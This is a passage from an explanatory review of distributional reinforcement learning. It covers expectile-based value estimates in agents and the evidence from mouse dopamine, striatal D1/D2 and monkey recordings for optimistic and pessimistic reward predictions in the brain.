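An agent that explored by choosing actions with a high upper expectile would mistake randomness in the payouts for uncertainty about their average, as would an agent using Thompson sampling that drew from the payout distribution. Suppose one lever pays 10 or nothing with equal chance and another always pays 6. At τ = 0.8, the agent would value the first lever at 8, although its average payout is 5. It would always choose that lever and lose an average of 1 per pull compared with the sure 6, however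 much data it had.

An agent could instead get a bonus that shrinks with experience by applying the expectile to its uncertainty about the mean payout. After n pulls of the noisy lever, the standard error of its mean is about 5/√n, so the 0.8-expectile of the plausible means is about 2.7/√n above the estimate. This bonus is 0.27 after 100 pulls and 0.03 after 10,000, while the upper expectile of the payouts stays 3 above the mean. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2020) similarly applies an agent's risk attitude to its uncertainty about how the environment works.

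An agent that uses nested expectiles becomes more biased towards noise over many steps. At τ = 0.8, it values 100 coin flips that each pay 1 or 0 at 80, although their mean total is 50. It could therefore stay in a noisy part of the environment and ignore an unopened door with a guaranteed reward behind it. The door gets no bonus because nothing has made the channels' estimates of its value diverge.

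Strong pessimism can also prevent exploration. At τ = 0.05, a bad surprise lowers an estimate 19 times as much as an equally large good surprise raises it, so an agent may avoid an action after one unlucky result and never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. Luo and Delage found that their agents did worse in the tasks with neural networks when the risk level was very low, possibly because the agents were still uncertain about the environment.

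## Evidence from dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. If a cue has already predicted the reward, they respond to it less or not at all. If a predicted reward fails to arrive, their firing dips below its usual (baseline) rate. Neurons would behave this way if their change in firing were proportional to the prediction error δ. In the classical theory, they all signal the same δ, which trains the brain's estimate of the mean reward. Their branches reach much of the brain, so they could broadcast this one number to all those areas.

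Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, found that nearly all the dopamine neurons they recorded in mice followed the same response curve, as expected if the neurons all broadcast a single prediction error. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that the neurons carry separate signals with different biases, some optimistic and some pessimistic.

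### What the two theories predict

A neuron's reversal point is the reward size at which its response changes from below baseline to above it. At that size the prediction error δ is zero, so the reversal point equals the neuron's prediction V.

In one of the tasks, thirsty mice received 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 μl of water. According to Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, 31% of the rewards were 5 μl and about 8% were 20 μl, and the mean was 5.21 μl. If value is proportional to volume, expectile channels that have settled would reverse at these sizes:

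| τ | Reversal point | Response to 5 μl |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 μl | Above baseline |
| 0.2 | 2.9 μl | Above baseline |
| 0.5 | 5.2 μl | Just below baseline |
| 0.8 | 8.5 μl | Below baseline |
| 0.9 | 10.9 μl | Below baseline |

In the classical theory, every neuron behaves like the one in the middle row. Some may respond more strongly than others, but they all switch from slower to faster firing at the same reward size. If the neurons instead carry optimistic and pessimistic value estimates, the same 5 μl reward should make some fire faster and others slower.

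### Seven reward sizes

Eshel and colleagues made dopamine neurons in mice sensitive to blue light, and counted a cell as a dopamine neuron if light pulses reliably made it fire. They recorded 40 such neurons in five mice. In half of the rewarded trials, an odour came 1.5 seconds before the water but did not depend on the amount. In the other half, the water came without an odour.

Dabney and colleagues measured each neuron's firing from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the reward. They left out the first 200 milliseconds because the neurons initially respond to the click of the feeder, regardless of how much water follows. For each neuron, they then found the reward size that best separated its negative responses from its positive ones.

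Some neurons reversed between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest. To check whether these differences were just noise, the researchers randomly split each neuron's trials into halves and estimated the reversal point from each half. Over 1,000 splits, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.58 (P = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵). In response to 5 μl, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above baseline and 10 significantly below it. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 were above and 5 were below.

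Each neuron's reversal point is still a rough estimate. After the standard correction for using only half of the trials, the reliability for the full data is about 0.73, so about a quarter of the variation between neurons' measured reversal points is noise.

### Three cues

In the second task, the reward was always 3.75 μl of water, and each of three odours signalled a different chance of receiving it: 10%, 50% or 90%. Eshel and colleagues recorded 31 dopamine neurons in five mice, and Dabney and colleagues analysed the neurons' responses to the odours.

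Just before an odour, the mouse can't tell when the next trial will start, so its prediction is low. The odour raises the prediction to the value of that cue, and this jump is itself a positive prediction error. If the reward counts as 1 and the prediction starts from zero, the jumps are:

| τ | 10% cue | 50% cue | 90% cue | Position of the 50% cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
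| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The last column gives the position of the response to the 50% cue on a scale from 0 (the response to the 10% cue) to 1 (the response to the 90% cue). A pessimistic channel has a position near 0, and an optimistic one has a position closer to 1. The position doesn't depend on how strongly a neuron fires overall, because doubling all three responses leaves it unchanged.

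A mouse's general attitude to risk could also move the 50% cue up or down this scale, but in the classical theory it would do so equally for every neuron. Dabney and colleagues therefore compared each neuron with the average neuron rather than with 0.5, so "optimistic" here means more optimistic than average. Ten of the 31 neurons were significantly optimistic and nine were significantly pessimistic. Dabney and colleagues put the number expected by chance at about three, although 5% of 31 is between one and two. In the mouse with the most neurons, four were optimistic and five pessimistic, out of 16 or 17 (the paper gives both totals).

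Neighbouring neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA showed the same mixture of optimistic and pessimistic cells. These cells probably supply the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract from the reward. In one mouse, 12 of 36 were optimistic and 11 were pessimistic.

Optimistic neurons predict more water, so their prediction errors are smaller when it arrives. But if a neuron's firing scales with its learning rates, a higher learning rate for positive errors can cancel this difference. When the water arrives after the 50% cue, the channel with τ = 0.9 has an error of 0.1, which it multiplies by 0.9. The channel with τ = 0.1 has an error of 0.9, which it multiplies by 0.1. Both responses are 0.09. Dabney and colleagues point out that this removes much of the relationship one would otherwise expect between a neuron's responses to the cue and to the reward.

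### The link between slope and reversal point

Dabney and colleagues propose that dopamine neurons' firing already reflects the imbalance between a channel's α⁺ and α⁻. If so, an optimistic neuron's firing should rise steeply as rewards increase above its reversal point and fall gently as they decrease below it.

The researchers fitted one straight line to each neuron's responses above its reversal point and another to those below, then calculated τ from the two slopes. The average τ was 0.48, close to unbiased, but τ differed significantly between neurons. Neurons with a higher τ also tended to have higher reversal points (P = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵), as the theory predicts. This relationship also held within the mouse with the most neurons (P = 0.002). To avoid errors that would affect both measurements, the researchers calculated τ from one half of the trials and the reversal point from the other.

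Finally, the researchers treated each neuron's reversal point as the expectile at that neuron's τ and searched for the distribution that best fitted these expectiles. The decoded distribution had several peaks, which matched those of the real reward distribution. Altering the τ values made the match much worse.

Decoding also worked for the three cues, but this is weaker evidence. The slopes were not available in that task, so the researchers inferred each neuron's τ from its response to the 50% cue. For an even chance of a reward of 1, a channel's value equals τ, so this method partly guarantees the good match for that cue. Tano and colleagues' simulations had also shown that an expectile decoder can succeed with neurons that use a different code.

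### One response curve or many?

Eshel and colleagues had fitted a single curve to the average response and then scaled it up or down for each neuron. The curve was

f(r) = f_max · √r / (√r + √σ)

where r is the reward size, f_max is the highest possible response and σ is the reward that produces half of it. The neurons' responses to 20 μl ranged from 2 to almost 30 spikes per second above baseline, but scaling this one curve explained on average 84% of the variation in a neuron's responses to different sizes. Multiplying a curve by a positive number doesn't move the point where it crosses zero, so pure scaling leaves no room for different reversal points.

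The two analyses used different time windows. Eshel and colleagues' window began at the moment of reward, so it included the early burst that follows a reward of any size. Dabney and colleagues repeated the original analysis and found that the common curve explained 80% of the total variance in the original window but only 40% in their own. Large rewards produce the largest responses and dominate the fit, so even in the original window the curve poorly predicted responses below baseline.

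Some of the other 60% must be noise rather than meaningful diversity. Dabney and colleagues tested the slopes more directly by predicting each trial from all the others. Giving every neuron its own τ reduced the squared prediction error by 3.4%, a small but very reliable gain (P = 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹). In their simulations, a gain of this size corresponded to a roughly 50% difference in how well the decoded distribution matched the true one. These simulations assumed that noise was independent across neurons, whereas Eshel and colleagues had found strong correlations between the trial-to-trial fluctuations of neurons recorded together.

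Eshel and colleagues also found that a cue signaling a 50% chance of reward cut the response to the reward by about 54%, and that across neurons the responses with and without the cue had a correlation of 0.82. They took this as a sign that every neuron subtracts the same proportion. In the expectile theory, the proportion is V, which for this cue ranges from 10% at τ = 0.1 to 90% at τ = 0.9. But even with proportions this varied, the correlation would be high if the neurons differed a lot in overall response strength. If τ were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, and the standard deviation of response strength were 80% of its mean, the correlation would still be about 0.75.

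Most of a dopamine neuron's response can follow a curve shared across neurons, while a smaller part differs reliably from cell to cell. Researchers disagree about whether that smaller part encodes the reward distribution.

### Other ways to produce the pattern

Dabney and colleagues simulated several models to see which could reproduce their two main findings in the task with seven reward sizes:

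| Model | Different reversal points? | Link between τ and reversal point |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prediction, plus noise | No | None |
| One shared prediction, a fixed offset for each neuron and a response that levels off | Apparently | Negative |
| One shared prediction and an offset that acts only when the reward arrives | Yes | None |
| One shared prediction, different slopes and a response that levels off | Apparently | No positive link |
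| Different predictions, from unequal learning at the synapses | Yes | None |
| Different predictions, from unequal slopes in firing | Yes | Positive |
| Recorded neurons | Yes | Positive |

Neurons with the same true reversal point can produce consistently different estimates when noise blurs the point at which a nearly flat response crosses the baseline. Estimates from each half of the trials then contain the same error, so reliable reversal points alone do not establish the distributional theory.

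The link with τ is stronger evidence against the alternatives. Distributional learning could still have been correct without this link, because the brain could apply unequal learning rates at the synapses that receive dopamine. Each neuron would then have its own prediction, but the bias wouldn't appear in its firing slopes.

Fitting the wrong response curve can create a false link between reversal point and asymmetry. Suppose every neuron's response has the same sign as the error and a magnitude equal to the square root of the error's size, and the rewards are 0 and 10. A neuron that reverses at 2 responds with −1.41 to the reward of 0 and +2.83 to the reward of 10. Straight lines from its reversal point have slopes of 0.71 below and 0.35 above, giving an estimated τ of 0.33. For a neuron that reverses at 8, the slopes are swapped and the estimated τ is 0.67. Neither neuron is biased, but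 the second appears more optimistic because the larger reward is closer to its reversal point, where the curve is steeper.

Dabney and colleagues give two reasons to think that this did not produce their result. First, the measured responses were close to straight lines on each side of the reversal points, and only 6 of 79 statistical tests favoured a curve that flattens. Second, they refitted the data with a function that flattens more than the responses do, which should remove the artefact. The correlation fell to 0.41 but remained significant (P = 0.006). At that strength, τ accounts for about 17% of the variation in reversal points. Schütt and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 for 39 of the same neurons, but they estimated the reversal points and slopes together, without splitting the data to keep out shared errors.

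The theory also requires that the prediction an optimistic neuron trains feed back mainly to that neuron or to similar ones. In simulations, the distributional code persisted when each prediction also reached neighbouring neurons, but with complete mixing all the channels learned the mean. Matias (2025) argues in *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* that dopamine neurons with widespread connections can carry such a code.

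### Few mice, pooled sessions

The five mice in the size task contributed 3, 6, 9, 16 and 6 neurons, and those in the cue task contributed 1, 4, 16, 1 and 9. One mouse supplied 40% of the neurons in the size task, and one supplied just over half in the cue task. The tests within single mice show that the diversity isn't only due to differences between animals, but they can't show how common it is among mice.

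Neurons from the same mouse mostly came from different recording sessions. If a mouse expected more water on some days than on others, neurons from different days could look optimistic or pessimistic even if they all shared one prediction on any given day. Dabney and colleagues checked for this using how much the mice licked before the reward. Within a session, neurons fired more on trials when the mouse licked more. Across sessions, however, a neuron's optimism about the 50% cue was unrelated to whether the mouse licked as if it were optimistic about that cue. The best evidence comes from four neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse. They differed significantly in their optimism about the 50% cue (P = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷), which differences between days can't explain.

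The sample also covers only part of the dopamine system, since all the neurons came from the lateral part of one midbrain region, the ventral tegmental area. Eshel and colleagues had identified 43 dopamine neurons in the size task and left out three whose firing fell after rewards. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that different sets of dopamine cells represent sounds, movements and rewards in different ways and send their signals to different parts of the brain. "Distributional" in that title refers to how information is spread over cells, and the study does not test for a code of reward probabilities. Its results suggest another source of diversity, since cells that receive different information could make different predictions without any bias in how they learn.

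### Normalised reward coding

Louie's *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) reproduces the main findings without unequal learning rates. Each neuron first converts the reward R into

U(R) = R² / (σ² + R²)

and then learns the mean of U with an ordinary learning rate. Small rewards fall on the part of the curve that grows steeper and large rewards on the part that levels off, and σ sets where one gives way to the other. Here are two such neurons after they have learned the rewards in the mouse task:

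| σ | Reversal point | Response to 0.1 μl | Response to 20 μl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 μl | −0.74 | +0.24 |
| 20 | 6.3 μl | −0.09 | +0.41 |

The first neuron looks pessimistic and the second optimistic. Both have equal learning rates, but their different curves produce different reversal points and slopes, which are positively linked, as in the recordings. Louie also fed the reversal points and slopes of 40 simulated neurons into the expectile decoder and recovered the reward distributions. The difference in σ could come from variation in how strongly reward signals reach each neuron.

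Neither theory easily explains the most extreme neurons. With an exponent of 2, a normalised neuron can only reverse between 0.36 and 7.4 μl in this task, whatever its σ. Raising the exponent to 3.5, the highest value that Louie cites from fits to neural data, extends the upper limit to about 10.2 μl, which is barely inside the 10 to 20 μl range where some neurons reversed. An expectile channel can reverse anywhere between the smallest and largest rewards, but to reverse below 0.3 μl it needs a τ under 0.003, so its negative slope would have to be at least 370 times its positive one. If value grows as the 0.39th power of volume, a function that Eshel and colleagues found to fit the average response well, the limit on τ only rises to about 0.014. Because the measured reversal points are noisy, these extreme cases don't establish which theory is right.

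Doubling every reward would be a better test. An expectile channel would keep its τ, and its reversal point would double, for example from 6.3 to 12.6 μl. The reversal point of the normalised neuron with σ = 20 would rise only to 10.3 μl, and the neuron would become less optimistic, because more of the rewards would fall where its curve levels off. This test assumes that σ stays fixed. Louie also considers a σ that adapts to recent rewards, and if it doubled along with them, the two theories would make the same prediction.

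Learning speed could distinguish the theories even then, as it could distinguish curved utility from unequal learning rates. Dabney and colleagues predict that optimistic neurons are slower than pessimistic ones to lower their predictions when rewards get worse, whereas a normalised neuron learns at the same rate whether it is raising or lowering its prediction. They also predict that neurons keep their order of optimism from one task to another, but normalised neurons should too, so this result would not distinguish the theories.

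### An efficient code

Schütt and colleagues start from a possible purpose of the neurons, which is to convey as much information about reward as possible for a given average number of spikes. They assume that each neuron's response is an S-shaped function of reward and work out which population does this best. In the best population, more neurons have their midpoints where rewards are common, and their curves are steeper there. Neurons that respond only to large rewards are seldom active, so they can respond more strongly without adding many spikes to the average. With the exponent they fitted to the mouse data, a neuron whose midpoint is at the 90th percentile of rewards has a maximum response about three times that of a neuron at the median.

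This also links slope to reversal point. In a neuron with a low reversal point, the baseline rate lies near the top of the S-shaped curve, where it flattens, so firing falls more steeply than it rises. The opposite holds in a neuron with a high reversal point, because its baseline lies near the bottom of the curve.

The efficient code predicts that neurons with higher reversal points have larger maximum responses and less steep S-curves. The expectile theory predicts neither, and both held in the mouse recordings (r = 0.64 for maximum response and r = −0.55 for steepness). There is some risk of an artefact here too. If a neuron's response is still rising at 20 μl, the data don't determine where it would level off, and an overestimate of the maximum tends to go with a later midpoint and a shallower curve.

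Schütt and colleagues also used recordings that Rothenhoefer and colleagues had made in two macaque monkeys. After one cue, the monkeys received 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 ml of juice with equal probability. After another, they received 0.4 ml on 11 of 15 trials and each of the other amounts on 2 of 15. The mean reward was the same, but 31 of 40 neurons had steeper responses after the second cue. The efficient code predicts this for 39 of 40, because it makes neurons more sensitive where rewards are concentrated.

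Biased expectile channels would also show some of this effect. At τ = 0.2, the reversal point is 0.30 ml for the first cue and 0.34 ml for the second, so with the second cue more of the range of rewards lies below the reversal point, where the channel's response is steeper. A straight line fitted to the responses to all three amounts is 18% steeper as a result. The same is true at τ = 0.8, while at τ = 0.5 nothing changes. The monkey data would therefore favour the efficient code only if the slopes also changed in unbiased neurons, or changed by more than the shift in reversal points can explain.

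The efficient code conflicts less with distributional learning than normalisation does. Schütt and colleagues show that neurons can learn their positions in this code by taking unequal steps up and down, much as in the two-rate rule, while separate rules adjust the steepness and maximum of their responses. The code's efficiency changes little whether the neurons settle at quantiles or expectiles. The brain might therefore spread out its reversal points for efficiency, using unequal learning rates to do so.

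None of these comparisons shows that biased firing causes biased learning. To test this, Dabney and colleagues suggest using light to activate only the optimistic or only the pessimistic neurons. If each neuron trains its own prediction, this should change the distribution the animal learns and, as a result, its behaviour.

### Adding the timing of rewards

The expectile theory combines a reward's size and delay into a single discounted return. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) argues that dopamine neurons represent the two separately. As in Tano and colleagues' Laplace code, neurons differ in their discount factors as well as in their responses to reward size, so the population can represent which rewards are likely and when.

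Suppose a cue means that a reward of 4 will arrive in 3 seconds. A neuron that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per second predicts 2.92, but an immediate reward of 2.92 would give the same prediction. A second neuron with a factor of 0.5 predicts 0.50. The first prediction is 5.83 times the second, which is (0.9/0.5)³, so the delay must be 3 seconds and the reward 4. The same method works for uncertain rewards but requires more neurons.

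The theory concerns the joint distribution of reward size and delay. One cue might predict either a small reward soon or a large one later, and another cue either a large reward soon or a small one later. If each cue's two outcomes are equally likely, the cues have the same distribution of sizes and the same distribution of delays, but a thirsty animal that needs a lot of water quickly should prefer the second. Sousa (2024) describes the representation as an efficient code that adapts to the statistics of the environment, which makes it similar to the proposal of Schütt and colleagues.

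The supplement to the 2025 paper lists 43 dopamine neurons, identified with light, from six mice and 21 sessions. Two mice supplied 29 of the neurons, so this sample is about as uneven as the earlier ones. But nine sessions yielded at least two neurons and one yielded six, which allows more comparisons between neurons recorded under exactly the same rewards and delays.

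## Optimistic and pessimistic values in the striatum and prefrontal cortex

Dopamine recordings show prediction errors, but a distributional code also requires separate value predictions and wiring that keeps each error paired with the prediction used to compute it. Researchers have looked for these predictions in the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons, and in the prefrontal cortex.

### D1 and D2 neurons

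The striatum, which lies deep below the cortex, receives information from cortical neurons about the current situation, such as which odour is present. Dopamine changes the strength of the connections (synapses) between these cortical neurons and striatal neurons. In the standard theory, these strengths store the value estimates.

Most striatal neurons belong to one of two types, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. A rise in dopamine mainly strengthens recently active synapses on D1 neurons, and a dip mainly strengthens those on D2 neurons. Shin, Kim and Jung (2018), in *Differential coding of reward and movement information*, found that D1 activity in mice tends to increase with the value of an expected reward, while D2 activity tends to decrease. If D1 neurons learn mostly from good surprises and D2 neurons mostly from bad ones, they could encode optimistic and pessimistic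 value estimates, respectively.

The evidence is better for D1 neurons than for D2 neurons. Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, recorded both types while mice learned which cues came with a reward. D1 neurons distinguished the cues increasingly well, in step with the animals' behaviour. D2 neurons changed only modestly, and the changes were unrelated to behaviour.

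*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* also describes a theoretical problem with the D2 rule. D2 neurons suppress actions. If an animal turns left, with a bad result, while the D2 neurons that suppress right turns are active, the dopamine dip strengthens those neurons' synapses and makes another left turn more likely. The paper proposes that choosing an action also activates the D2 neurons that suppress it, so the dip strengthens the neurons that suppress left turns. This problem concerns the choice of actions, whereas the experiments on reward distributions mostly concern predictions.

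### Cues with the same mean

In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the striatum represents more than the mean reward. In the task, detailed in the 2024 preprint by Lowet and colleagues, thirsty mice smelled one of six odours for a second, and any water came two seconds later. Two odours meant no water ("Nothing"), two meant 4 μl every time ("Fixed"), and two meant 2 or 6 μl with equal chance ("Variable"). Fixed and Variable have the same mean, so a learner that tracks only the mean would value them equally. Using two odours for each distribution let the researchers separate responses to the distribution from responses to a particular smell.

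The mice licked equally often in anticipation of Fixed and Variable rewards. A program that also used their face movements, pupils and running could barely distinguish the two reward types (p = 0.053 against chance).

The researchers used thin probes that record many cells at once to measure 13,997 neurons in 12 mice over 71 sessions. They analysed activity in the last second before the reward. The main pattern of activity accounted for 73% of the variation across odours and separated rewarded from unrewarded odours. The
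 second pattern accounted for 10%, and along it a Fixed and a Variable odour were further apart than two odours with the same reward distribution (p = 0.006).

A classifier trained to tell one Fixed odour from one Variable odour also distinguished the other pair better than chance (p = 0.001), so the neurons represented something that the two Variable odours had in common. A neural network could also decode whole reward distributions from the neurons' activity.

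Few individual neurons simply tracked variance, fewer than expected by chance given the neurons' responses to particular odours. The information was spread over a population, with about 11% of neurons contributing consistently to the classifiers, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Of nine subregions, only the lateral shell of the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, passed every test.

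These recordings are correlational, and nine of the 12 mice had a dopamine lesion in the opposite hemisphere. In the three intact mice, behaviour differed slightly between Fixed and Variable (p = 0.032), so small differences in movement or arousal might account for some of the neural difference.

### The reflected-expectile model

Lowet and colleagues explain the results with a model they call reflected expectile distributional reinforcement learning, or REDRL. It adds the two cell types to the simple population of channels, and learning takes three steps:

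1. Each dopamine neuron signals the error for its own channel, with its own pair of slopes, as in Dabney and colleagues' theory.
2. The striatal synapse multiplies this response by a second factor. In the researchers' illustration, D1 synapses multiply rises by 3 and dips by 0.75, and D2 synapses do the opposite.
3. The result changes the prediction. D1 activity goes up when the prediction goes up, while D2 activity is a constant minus the prediction.

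The third step is the "reflection". When a reward is better than expected, dopamine rises and the D2 neuron's synapses weaken. The neuron's activity falls, and this lower activity represents a higher prediction.

A channel's τ now depends on both asymmetries. If a dopamine neuron has equal slopes, a D1 neuron that learns from it has τ = 3/3.75 = 0.8, and a D2 neuron has τ = 0.2. For the Variable odour, the D1 and D2 neurons predict 5.2 and 2.8 μl respectively. Unlike in the simple model, two dopamine neurons with identical slopes can reverse at different points in REDRL, because one is paired with a D1 neuron and the other with a D2 neuron. Across the population, REDRL still predicts the link between slope and reversal point that Dabney and colleagues found.

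For their main simulations, Lowet and colleagues used ten channels with evenly spaced τ from 0.05 to 0.95, and assigned the upper five to D1 and the lower five to D2. If D2 activity is 6 minus the prediction, the averages are:

| Cue | D1 prediction and activity | D2 prediction | D2 activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fixed | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Variable | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A reflected expectile code predicts that both cell types are more active for Variable than for Fixed, and the recorded neurons did fire slightly more for Variable on average (p = 0.006). An unreflected code doesn't predict this difference, because its higher optimistic predictions and lower pessimistic ones cancel out.

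According to the table, Variable should also be further from Nothing than Fixed is in D1 neurons (5 against 4), but closer in D2 neurons (3 against 4). To test this, the researchers imaged calcium, which rises when a cell fires, in 945 D1 neurons from four mice and 1,106 D2 neurons from four others. Along the main pattern of activity, the distances differed in the predicted direction in both types (p = 0.001 for D1 and p < 0.001 for D2). Each type on its own also distinguished Fixed from Variable.

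This is the most specific evidence for the division into optimistic D1 and pessimistic D2 neurons, but it is correlational. The researchers had to pool the neurons of all four mice of each type, so the p-values don't show how much the result varies from mouse to mouse. The data also don't show that the neural code uses expectiles, because a reflected quantile model makes nearly the same predictions and fits about as well.

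### Removing dopamine and switching cells on and off

To test whether dopamine is necessary, Lowet and colleagues injected one side of the striatum, before training, with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. In five mice, they then compared 2,596 neurons on the damaged side with 2,283 on the other. The separation between rewarded and unrewarded odours did not differ significantly between the two sides (p = 0.676). The extra separation between Fixed and Variable was smaller on the damaged side (p = 0.026), and the difference between them was less consistent from one pair of odours to the other (p = 0.009).

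The loss of dopamine therefore disrupted the representation of variance. This doesn't show that the brain can learn means without dopamine, because some dopamine neurons survived and the healthy hemisphere could have supplied the mean through the cortex. The damage was also permanent, so dopamine might have been necessary for learning the distributions, for expressing them during the recordings, or both. Even if it was necessary for learning, the experiment doesn't show that the dopamine errors had to be biased.

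The researchers also used light to excite or inhibit D1 or D2 neurons during the two seconds before the reward. They used 12 mice for excitation and 13 for inhibition, and changed the Variable reward to 0 or 8 μl to make the expected effects larger. In the model, inhibition sets a cell's activity to 0 and excitation sets it to 8, and licking follows the average of all the predictions. If D2 activity is 8 minus the prediction, the average should change by:

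| Manipulation | Nothing | Fixed | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibit D1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Excite D1 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Inhibit D2 | +4 | +2 | +3 |
| Excite D2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Stimulating D1 neurons increased licking after the Nothing odour (p < 0.001), and this increase was significantly larger than after the other two odours. Inhibiting D2 neurons increased licking after all three odours. Of the models compared, the two reflected models best fitted the changes in licking.

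This shows that D1 and D2 activity affects anticipatory behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for a distributional code. Older theories, in which D1 neurons promote actions and D2 neurons suppress them, also predict the overall directions of the effects. A distributional theory also predicts that the effects differ between Fixed and Variable, but all the significant differences were between Nothing and another cue. When the researchers inhibited D2 neurons, licking increased more after rewarded odours than after Nothing, whereas the model predicts the largest increase after Nothing. These differences were not significant, so they are only weak evidence against the model. The model comparison used only 12 average changes, one for each cell in the table.

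### One shared error or separate errors?

REDRL needs separate errors for its channels. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* (Mikhael and Bogacz, 2016) describes an older model in which D1 and D2 neurons learn from one shared error. The difference between their activities approximates the mean reward, and the sum measures the spread. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025) compares simple versions of the two designs in simulations.

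Suppose the reward is 1 or 3 with equal chance. The D1 value has a learning rate of 0.15 for positive errors and 0.05 for negative ones, and the D2 value has the reverse. If each value learns from its own prediction error, they settle at the expectiles for τ = 0.75 and 0.25, which are 2.5 and 1.5.

With a shared error, the D1 and D2 values both learn from the reward minus their total. The total settles around the mean of 2, so the errors are +1 and −1. An error of +1 raises the D1 value by 0.15 and the D2 value by 0.05. An error of −1 lowers them by 0.05 and 0.15. After one of each, the D1 value is 0.1 higher and the D2 value is 0.1 lower. As these updates repeat, the total stays around 2 while the gap between the two values grows without limit.

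Kato and Morita prevent this by letting all values decay by 1% at each of the five time steps in a trial. At the last step before the reward, the averages are then roughly:

| Design | D1 and D2 values, reward of 1 or 3 | D1 and D2 values, reward always 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate errors, no decay | 2.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Shared error, with decay | 1.8 and −0.2 | 1.2 and 0.4 |

A shared error can therefore still encode the spread of rewards, although the D1 and D2 values differ even when the reward is constant. Decay keeps the total at about 1.6, so a steady reward of 2 always produces a positive error, which raises the D1 value more than the D2 value.

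The main disadvantage of the shared error appears earlier in the trial. Because the total is about 1.6 for both kinds of reward and is the target for the step before, information about the spread is mostly lost one step back. In the simulations, the shared design distinguished the two kinds of reward well only at the last step, while the separate design did so throughout.

The designs also differ in their prediction errors. Decay keeps lowering the predictions, so positive errors continue even after learning and grow as the reward approaches. Without decay, the only large error before the reward comes at the cue. Researchers have seen both patterns in the nucleus accumbens, where dopamine ramps up towards the reward in the medial shell and responds sharply to the cue in the lateral shell. Kato and Morita propose that the medial shell uses a shared error with decay and the lateral shell uses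 separate errors. This would also explain why Lowet and colleagues found the strongest distributional coding in the lateral shell. But Kato and Morita acknowledge that only one mouse provided enough medial-shell neurons for that comparison. In addition, no experiment has demonstrated the proposed decay of striatal synapses.

Lowet and colleagues think it would be hard for D1 and D2 neurons to receive separate errors in much of the striatum, because dopamine neurons branch widely and D1 and D2 neurons are intermingled. They suggest that some dopamine neurons form closed loops with D1 neurons and others with D2 neurons, a prediction they leave for anatomists to test.

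The separation between channels may not have to be perfect. If each error subtracts 75% of its own channel's value plus 25% of the other's, the errors for the reward of 1 or 3 still reverse at 2.5 and 1.5, but the values move further apart, to 3 and 1. With a 60–40 mixture, the values reach 4.5 and −0.5, and with equal shares they never converge. Reversal points in dopamine neurons could therefore look the same whether the channels are fully separate or partly mixed.

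### How far dopamine signals spread

Matias measured activity in dopamine axons across the striatum of mice. Reward prediction errors appeared everywhere, but responses to unpleasant events varied by region. For example, a puff of air activated dopamine axons in the upper medial striatum, while axons in the upper lateral striatum responded only briefly, with a rise and a fall.

A regional signal can come from many different neurons, so Matias also recorded individual dopamine neurons and identified where they projected. The neurons that carried pure reward prediction errors projected to the lateral accumbens shell and broadly across the striatum, and the differences among them fitted a quantile-like code. These findings make it less likely that each region has its own private set of optimistic and pessimistic neurons. They don't show whether D1 and D2 neurons within a region receive different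 errors, as REDRL requires.

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence that D1 neurons and dopamine neurons form a loop. They paired an odour with light that stimulated dopamine axons in the lateral accumbens, in place of a real reward. D1 neurons gradually responded more to the odour, but D2 neurons did not, which fits the learning rule for dopamine rises. The stimulation didn't test whether dips strengthen D2 neurons' synapses.

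When D1 neurons were stimulated directly, dopamine neurons fired a burst as D1 activity began, fell below baseline while it continued, and dipped when it stopped. If D1 activity represents V, the temporal-difference error γV(s′) − V(s) follows the same pattern. It is positive when V jumps, slightly negative while V stays constant (because γ is below 1), and strongly negative when V drops. In a separate experiment with real rewards, silencing the lateral accumbens made dopamine neurons respond much more to predicted water, but not to unpredicted water. This suggests the region supplies part of the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract.

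D1 values thus feed into the errors that train them, but Campbell and colleagues stimulated D1 neurons as a group, so they could not tell whether an optimistic neuron's signal returns to its own dopamine neuron. The artificial training also produced only small responses, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, quotes outside researchers who admire the work but note that it doesn't rule out a rival theory of dopamine or show that the stimulation changes animals' choices.

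### Asymmetric scaling and asymmetric learning in monkeys

An optimistic neuron could differ from a pessimistic one in two ways. With asymmetric scaling, its firing changes more for positive errors than for equally large negative ones. With asymmetric learning, its prediction moves further after positive errors than after equally large negative ones. In the expectile theory of dopamine, asymmetric scaling causes asymmetric learning, but the two can occur separately. For example, if other cells corrected for the unequal firing, a neuron with asymmetric scaling would still learn the mean.

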